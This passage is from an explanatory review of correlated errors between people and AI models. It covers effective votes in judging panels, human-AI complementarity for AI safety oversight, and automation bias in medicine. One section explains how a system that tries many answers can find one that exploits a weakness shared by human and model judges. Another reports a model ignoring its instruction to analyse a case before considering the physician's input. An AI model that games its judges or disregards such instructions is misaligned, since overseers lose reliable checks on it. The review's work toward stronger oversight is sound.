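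The score is more useful as a measure of what a checker with a web browser can achieve. The participant gave false answers to 6% of the questions, so the participant and the model could have shared errors on at most 6%.

### Believable conclusions

Many people accept this invalid argument: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. To see why it is invalid, suppose that Ann and Ben are the only students, and that both read but neither writes essays. Carla, who is not a student, does both. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion is false.

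People are much less likely to accept an argument that concludes "some students are professors" than one of exactly the same form that concludes "some students write essays". Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite an earlier experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

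Lampinen and colleagues gave people and five LLMs newly written arguments that the models could not have memorised. The researchers kept the logical form fixed while making the conclusion believable, unbelievable or nonsensical. People and all five models were more accurate when the conclusion's believability matched its validity. Their main error was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Since only the content varied, and the verdicts of both people and models changed with it, believability is a cause of errors in both.

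When a common cause gives both people and a model high error rates, they must make some of the same errors. If people wrongly accept 90% of a set of invalid arguments and a model wrongly accepts 80%, at least 70% of the set must be the same arguments wrongly accepted by both, because 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. This holds even if κ within that set is zero.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that the particular arguments people got wrong were harder for the models, even after accounting for believability and validity, but the relationship was weak. If the reported statistics are treated as coming from ordinary regressions, they correspond to a correlation of about 0.26 for these arguments and about 0.12 for a simpler task, with questions such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. On both tasks, the models tended to be more confident on the items that people answered faster.

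A third task, the Wason selection task, produced different wrong answers. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over D, which might not have a 3 behind it, and 7, which might have a D behind it. The 3 can't break the rule whatever is on its back, yet people often choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule.

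People and models both did better when the rule described a realistic situation, although the evidence was only marginal for two of the five models. But the models chose the two matching cards less often than people did, and more often chose the equivalent of F together with one of the number cards. A person's answer and a model's would therefore sometimes differ even when both were wrong. This difference between people's and models' errors is somewhat uncertain, because some of the models' errors looked more like people's when the researchers scored the answers another way.

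Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the effect of believability. Models may copy bad inferences from human writing, much as they copy imitative falsehoods. Or people and models may learn the same shortcut independently, because most of the conclusions they encounter are both believable and true. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by removing bad inferences from a model's training text. If the model still favoured believable conclusions, copying could not be the whole explanation.

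### What longer reasoning changes

The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested answered without first working through the problem. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could remove some of the shortcuts that models share with people. In one well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on problems of this type and found that writing out the steps helped them avoid the tempting answer. The ChatGPT models solved a great majority of the problems even when the prompt demanded the shortest possible reply, so questions that most people get wrong don't necessarily mislead models.

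However, more reasoning does not always help. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning improved models' answers to questions that depend on what a speaker means in a social situation. But it sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one on questions about everyday physics or the scope of a phrase.

Psychologists have found the same problem in people, who do worse at some tasks when they think aloud. Liu and colleagues (2024) used this research to predict where step-by-step reasoning would harm models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three tasks on which verbal reasoning made both people and models worse:

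- deciding whether new strings of letters fit a hidden set of rules, after seeing examples
- recognising a face among others that would have similar descriptions
- learning labels that mostly follow a rule but have exceptions

In each task, the useful information is hard to put into words. Someone who tries to explain why a string looks right may settle on a simple rule they can state and ignore a subtler pattern they have already learned. Writing out its reasoning could have a similar effect on a model.

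The resemblance was only partial. Deliberation did not reliably harm the models on other tasks where it harms people, possibly because a model can refer back to its written reasoning, while a person thinking through many details has to keep them in memory. The results also show only that accuracy fell for both, not whether people and models failed on the same strings or faces. To find that out, an experimenter would have to compare their answers item by item, with and without the instruction to reason.

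*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether this account extends to social bias. If implicit bias comes from the same kind of statistical learning as the letter rules, reasoning might weaken it too. Reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases, and the paper reports important limits to the explanation.

### Questions that are hard for both

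Some items contain too little information for either a person or a neural network to judge correctly. In the mammography study by Jiang and colleagues, the better model was about 1.6 times as likely to miss cancers that two radiologists had overlooked as it was to miss other cancers. Amoei and colleagues describe this as a partly shared blind spot.

Difficulty is the most likely explanation, since a small or hidden tumour leaves little evidence in a scan for a person or a model to find. A model could also learn to overlook signs that the people who labelled its training scans had overlooked. Comparing tumours of the same size in breasts of similar density would help separate these explanations. If the gap nearly disappeared, that would suggest that difficulty explains most of it.

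Even when people and a model find the same items hard, they may process them differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that a reasoning model wrote more before answering questions about sentences that people struggle to understand, such as ones that first suggest the wrong grammatical structure. But it also often wrote around 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) about simple comparison sentences. The paper therefore expresses doubt that the model's written reasoning works like human thought.

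Forecasting is an extreme case, because the answer does not exist yet. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people with forecasts by two GPT-5 models. One dataset, ForecastBench, had 181 questions about future events, and the other covered the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder correlated people's errors with the model's, where an error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The correlation was 0.963 for the events and 0.216 for the experiments.

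Forecasters can have correlated errors without making any mistake, so the first figure does not by itself show that people and the model made almost identical mistakes. Suppose two people each give 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of the events happen. Both forecasts are 0.3 too low whenever an event happens and 0.7 too high whenever it doesn't. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although 70% may have been the best possible forecast.

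The event forecasts were also strangely poor. Their mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, whereas always answering 50% would give at most 0.25. A linear rescaling reduced the human error to 0.154, so much of the shared error may be a general distortion that rescaling removes, rather than a failure on particular questions. The lower correlation for the survey experiments is probably a better guide to shared failures.

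Byun and Wilder also calculated when a person can safely use a model without knowing how accurate it is. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $h$ the person's forecast, scaled so that it is the best guess from that forecast alone, and $m$ the model's forecast. Suppose the covariance between $m$ and $\theta$ is at least $\delta$, and the covariance between the person's errors and the model's is at most $\gamma$. Then a fixed rule that adds some of $m$ to $h$ is guaranteed to reduce the mean squared error exactly when

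$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If half of the variation is noise, $\gamma$ must be less than half of $\delta$. For a better forecaster, with only 10% noise, $\gamma$ must be less than a tenth of $\delta$. Less shared error is therefore enough to remove the guarantee when the person is a better forecaster. Without the guarantee, the model may still help, but the person can't be sure of that in advance.

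Byun and Wilder then tried to make the model's errors differ from people's by changing the prompt. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation between the errors. Prompting for contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments lowered the correlation to −0.338. The model's own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining its forecasts with people's gave a slightly lower error than before. The combined error was 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for people's rescaled forecasts alone.

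The same approach reduced the correlation on the event questions only to 0.498. Prompting the model instead to estimate people's errors and correct for them raised it to 0.995. Asking a model to think differently from people is therefore an unreliable way to make its errors differ from theirs.

### When the answer key is wrong

As models improve, mistakes in the answer key may account for a growing share of their recorded errors. If the key is wrong on a share $k$ of items and a judge is wrong on a share $e$, roughly $k/(k+e)$ of the judge's recorded errors come from the key. If 5% of the key is wrong, this share is about 20% for a judge who errs on 20% of items and 83% for one who errs on 1%.

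Mistakes in the answer key can also make two judges' errors seem to overlap heavily when they are independent. Suppose a person and a model are each actually wrong on 1% of items, independently of each other, and neither ever gives the key's wrong answer. If the key is wrong on 5% of items, both will be marked wrong on all of those, and κ will be about 0.83. An experimenter who didn't check the key would conclude that the two judges fail almost entirely on the same questions.

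Wrong keys are common in some difficult tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six sets of physics problems widely used to test LLMs. They classified 308 cases and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the automatic grader and only 19 to the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. In another, the question didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

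For four of the six sets, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong. This would miss any question where the model and the answer key were wrong in the same way. But for a set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, they examined every question. Expert researchers had written this set, yet the physicists repaired 29 questions and discarded one, or 60% of the total.

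People might also make some of the model's remaining errors. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model used a standard result about the fragments' centre of mass to work out where they land. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing positions don't show where the centre of mass was at any one moment. A physics student could easily make the same mistake, but an experimenter would have to give people the problem to find out whether they do.

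An error in an expert's answer key can also make a correct model appear wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a leading specialist about a day or less. With web search and other tools, GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who wrote the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

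Disagreements led Chandra and colleagues to look again, so they would have missed a mistake that an expert and Astra had both made. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

A computer can check the reasoning in a mathematical proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

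The work described in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, exposed a flaw in a published argument for one important part of the proof, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They report completing the proof by a different route. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from its rules, including one a human reader might accept because the result seems right. The case is therefore better evidence for pairing AI agents with a formal checker than for trusting an LLM to judge a proof on its own.

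Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians who accepted the proof were therefore right that the theorem holds but wrong that the published argument proves it. An answer key containing only the theorem would have hidden their mistake.

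## Working out what people add to a panel of models

Majority voting works well when judges make their mistakes on different items. If they tend to make mistakes on the same items, the panel provides less information than its size suggests. The effective number of votes, which measures this loss, is the number of fully independent judges who would provide the same information as the panel.

### What a vote is worth

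Take a panel of $k$ judges and work out, for each item, the share of them who are wrong. If the judges err independently, this share stays fairly close to its average. If they err together, it swings between items that nearly all of them get right and items that nearly all of them get wrong. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's right-or-wrong record, and let $\rho$ be the error correlation (φ) averaged over all pairs of judges. The variance of the share is then

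$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a $\rho$ of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 votes and a hundred judges are worth 1.98. A panel of any size is worth at most $1/\rho$ votes.

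The formula does not include accuracy. Nine people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would err independently and so count as nine votes, but their majority would be right only half the time. The effective number of votes is therefore useful only alongside the judges' accuracies.

### Panels made only of models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLMs from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common label among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6.

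The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though nobody could have identified that model without an answer key. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

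Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same three sets. This comparison favours people because the answer key is the majority human label.

A made-up case shows what one person might add to the nine models. A tenth model like the others would raise the panel from 2.18 to 2.21 votes. A person whose errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with each model's would raise it to 2.40, or to about 2.53 if the person's verdict carried a quarter of the total weight. A person whose errors were as closely correlated with the models' errors as those are with each other would add no more than the tenth model.

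In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten LLM judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Each judge chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number does not predict how accurate the majority will be, and their comparison of panels on 400 pairs of answers supports this.

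| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Ties count as wrong here, which lowers the accuracy of the panel of ten. Even so, three accurate judges with highly correlated errors did better than eleven more varied ones. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixture of both had the most accurate majority (71.3%). Adding varied judges helped most when they were nearly as accurate as the others, and the same should apply to adding people.

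An analyst who ignores correlated errors can also mistake noise for a real difference between two AI systems. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each pair are not independent. In one set of comparisons, a test that assumed they were gave a significant result 79% of the time, while a test that counted each pair once did so only 52% of the time.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 LLMs on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks. Models from the same company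 matched more often than others, but accurate models tended to match each other even when they came from different companies.

Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options attract everyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link with accuracy, because they make up a larger share of a more accurate model's recorded errors.

Adding a model with a different design may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges that reason before they answer with Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, because the models tended to grade more strictly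 than the human raters whose labels formed the answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the effect of handing the verdicts Jev was unsure of to an LLM judge. This combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with cut-offs chosen using the answer key.

### Adding people to one model

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of what people add, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, all related to checking the work of AI systems. Some items were about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, and others about whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. The rest included puzzles, factual questions, and choices between two replies to a user.

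The researchers reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and tried a model on 100 to 200 items from each promising one. They kept only those on which the model was right less than 70% of the time. They dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model scored 95.8%. The results therefore come from tasks chosen to leave room for improvement, so people would probably add less on a typical task.

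The 416 raters were crowd workers, not specialists. Three of them judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each item five times, and its most common answer counted as the model's. People were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%, which gives these four cells:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
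| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of the items. They were both wrong about 1.7 times as often as that. Difficulty probably explains much of the excess, and the answer key may explain some of it. Shi and colleagues required only 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct. For the 800 choices between replies, the answer key recorded which reply the person in the original conversation preferred, and the judges never saw part of that conversation.

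People's errors still overlapped less with a model's errors than another model's did. On the 3,163 items set aside for testing, φ was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. A pair of judges is worth 2/(1 + φ) votes, so people and a model are worth about 1.42 votes, and the two models about 1.25.

This advantage was found with a committee of three people. On the cultural knowledge questions, the largest dataset, the committee was right 71.0% of the time, while a single rater was right only 60.2% of the time. A single person would therefore be less accurate than the committee, and possibly less useful when combined with the model.

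### Why the gain is hard to collect

A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either people or Sonnet have given it, would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. Shi and colleagues describe this as a considerable opportunity, but a perfect selector can gain even from a useless partner. On questions with two options, a coin toss would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, so a perfect selector choosing between Sonnet and the coin would score about 83%.

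The practical gain depends on how well anyone can tell which judge to trust. Exactly one of the two was right on 28.2% of the items, and in 55% of those cases it was Sonnet. A selector that picked the correct judge in 60% of those cases would beat Sonnet by only 1.4 points. To gain half of the possible 12.7 points, it would have to pick correctly about 77% of the time.

The researchers tried three main rules. The simplest chose whichever judge was more confident. Another used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and the third used both confidences to predict how likely each judge was to be right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, pair of judges and way of measuring or adjusting confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better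 single judge.

This average weights every combination equally and compares each with whichever judge was better on that dataset. When all test items were pooled, the rules did slightly better. Combining unaided people with Sonnet gained 0.7 to 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, while a perfect selector would have gained 12.1.

The rules did poorly mainly because confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. When one of Sonnet's right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and the figure for Gemini was 68%. Agreement among the three people was a worse guide to whether they were right, at 64%.

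Models were also confidently wrong about some dangerous cases. On a set of household tasks that specified the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while the reverse happened on only 2. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and in those cases a rule based on the consistency of its answers kept the model's verdict and discarded the human correction.

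People and Sonnet may differ partly in strictness rather than knowledge. People wrongly refused 15 safe household tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted. On reports by a simulated insider trader, Sonnet was too strict, calling 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly. Where strictness is the problem, adjusting Sonnet's threshold might fix many of the errors that adding people would fix.

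### When the raters had help

Shi and colleagues also had people judge the same items with help from a model. They adapted two kinds of help from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater.

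People's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But they corrected far fewer of the models' errors. On the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its suggestions. With Gemini's help, their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They did better on the items the models got right, which offset the loss in the overall score.

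From these figures, people who saw Sonnet's suggestions were wrong together with Sonnet on about 27.6% of the items, up from 22.0%. On the same items, the error correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.62, close to the correlation between Sonnet and Gemini. People with this help were therefore about as independent of Sonnet as Gemini was.

In one case, a user asked which of several statements about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The assistant's answer assumed the user was male, but then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it honest, even though the correct reading was one of the options on the screen.

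The comparison is not a randomised experiment. Each rater worked under only one condition per dataset, and the records don't show whether the conditions were assigned at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models had it when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own. That probably contributed to the worst result, a fall of 26.3 percentage points on factual questions when people saw Sonnet's suggestions.

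### Where combining judges worked

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did get a better result from confidence. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for accuracy. An AI fact-checker with web search rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed with the most common one. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several crowd workers.

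On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. That gain is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off for being among the best on these same sentences. However, a range of cut-offs below 74% also raised accuracy.

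People did better still when they could see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When raters saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. But in a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, unaided people were more accurate and the evidence no longer helped.

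The method worked because the AI's accuracy dropped sharply when its confidence was low, while people's dropped less. Shi and colleagues had to fit their rules across much more varied tasks, where confidence was less informative. But even in the fact-checking experiment, people never saw the errors the AI made on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. Its accuracy figures imply that these were about 125 of its roughly 236 errors.

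People added more in medical diagnosis, at least with older models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 responses from physicians on an online training platform. Five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case. Groups with both physicians and LLMs were more accurate than physicians alone or LLMs alone.

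Each diagnosis earned points according to its place on a list: 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The points also depended on how accurate the kind of judge that listed it had been on other cases. Leaving that aside, if a physician lists asthma and then pneumonia, and an LLM lists heart failure and then asthma, asthma wins with 1.5 points to heart failure's 1 because it is on both lists, although the two judges disagreed about which diagnosis was most likely.

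This works because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so wrong diagnoses tend to differ from one another while correct ones coincide. With only two options, all wrong answers are the same, and a disagreement between a person and a model doesn't show which one is right. This may be one reason the combination succeeded here without a selector, while Shi and colleagues gained so little. Zöller and colleagues also found that when two judges both put a wrong diagnosis first, they were more likely to have chosen the same one if both were LLMs than if one was a physician and the other an LLM.

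Physicians and LLMs still missed many of the same cases. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given LLM missed. Physicians and the LLM with the fewest misses were both wrong in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. The platform selects cases for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

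People may add less to newer models. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), one clinical AI system put the wrong diagnosis first in 27 of 150 primary care cases. At least one of four general LLMs was right in 19 of those 27. All five systems missed the other eight. In seven of those eight, every physician who responded was also wrong, so physicians could have supplied the right diagnosis in at most one. With so few cases, a mistake or two in the answer key would matter.

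*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a similar remainder of four cases out of 40, which most intermediate physicians, most senior physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all got wrong. Three such cases remained after the physicians received the model's help, which mainly gave them diagnoses that the model already had right.

### When a system searches for a shared error

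The analysis so far concerns the average over a fixed set of items. The problem is worse when an AI system can try many answers and keep one that the judges accept. This happens on a small scale when a developer generates a hundred answers and uses the highest-scoring one, and on a much larger scale when the developer trains a model to score well.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a share $q$ of a system's wrong answers would pass both a human judge and a model judge. If the system tries $m$ different wrong answers, and each has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

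$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

With $q$ at 2%, a system that tries 100 wrong answers finds one that passes with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

| Wrong answers that pass the panel | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (two models, say) | 4% | 34% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 2% (a person and a model) | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

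In this example, replacing one of two model judges with a person halves the risk for a single answer. Over 100 tries, it reduces the risk only from 98% to 87%. To keep that risk at 5%, the panel could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong answers. Mixed panels are therefore a much better safeguard for grading existing answers than for training a system against the panel's verdicts.

Real attempts are not independent. A hundred rewordings of the same mistake may all fail, which makes the risk lower than the formula suggests. Training can raise the risk, because the system learns from the attempts that succeed. The risk also depends on how often the system finds a right answer, since that may make a wrong one unnecessary.

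Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI might be harder to exploit than either alone, because an answer aimed at one judge's weaknesses still has to get past the other. The argument is good where their weaknesses differ, but a search that continues until both judges accept an answer will end on a weakness they share, if it can reach one. The effective number of votes does little to predict this because it is calculated from average correlations, and a panel can have a high effective number while still having a few such weaknesses.

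Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk directly, as the table shows. Telling the judges how many attempts the panel has already rejected would also help. An answer that passes on the first try and one that passes after 99 rejections may look the same, but the second is more likely to have passed by exploiting a mistake in the judging.

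## Keeping people and models from copying each other's errors

The effective number of votes calculated for a mixed panel is accurate only if its members answer separately. In everyday use, a doctor may read a model's diagnosis before deciding, or type a provisional diagnosis into the prompt. The doctor and the model can then make errors on the same cases, even if their errors fell on different cases in an audit. Shi and colleagues saw this happen when their raters corrected far fewer of a model's mistakes with its help than without it.

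### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Training does not reliably keep people from copying a model's errors, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

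Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. Only half of the second group's cases had wrong advice, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large.

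However, no group worked without a model, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the missing benefit of good advice. It doesn't show how well the same physicians would have done alone.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

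Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. The team's AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, though their notes could still contain some of its mistakes.

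### Learning a model's bias

People can pick up a model's bias even if they always answer first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. A network trained on their answers then called 65.3% of new sets sad. The same network was 96% accurate when trained on correct labels instead, so the bias came from the people's answers.

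The network exaggerated the bias because those answers were inconsistent. If labels have nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them are "sad", the best guess for every set is "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random labels like these, it answered "sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same slight bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Inconsistent labels may also help explain why the classifiers of offensive tweets exaggerated their labellers' tendency.

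Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces on their own and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 trials in which they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched on about a third of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their first answers were also "sad" more often, 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying its answers. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear change.

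The network's accuracy and bias imply that it called about half of the happy sets sad, but only about a fifth of the sad sets happy. People who lean towards "sad" will make more mistakes on happy sets, where the network already makes most of its own. Glickman and Sharot measured bias rather than how often people and the network were wrong about the same sets, but a shift towards "sad" would tend to increase these shared errors.

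People learn from accurate models too. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two effects were about equally large relative to where participants started, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking people is therefore a poor way to find out whether a model has biased them.

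### When the model follows the person

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two orders of working with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The model's instructions, quoted in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), told it to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input".

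The model didn't reliably follow this instruction. The researchers compared 29 of its analyses from each group with the three diagnoses that doctors in the second group had initially listed. The model's supposedly independent analysis included all three diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen a doctor's list, compared with 3% when it hadn't. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

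The researchers did this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the difference for diagnoses is far too large to be due to chance. This difference shows a loss of independence, but it doesn't measure how many errors were copied, since many of the repeated diagnoses may have been reasonable.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* provides evidence that a person's input can also make a model less accurate. It tested six LLMs on 1,273 medical exam cases in simulated consultations. Presenting the cases as ordinary conversations changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient showed a cognitive bias.

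An LLM's output depends on all the text in its prompt, so telling it to ignore part of that text is a weak safeguard. A better safeguard is to give the model only the case, save its answer, and then reveal the doctor's answer. The 3% figure comes from analyses that the model wrote without a doctor's answers in the prompt.

### Help that adds little where the model is wrong

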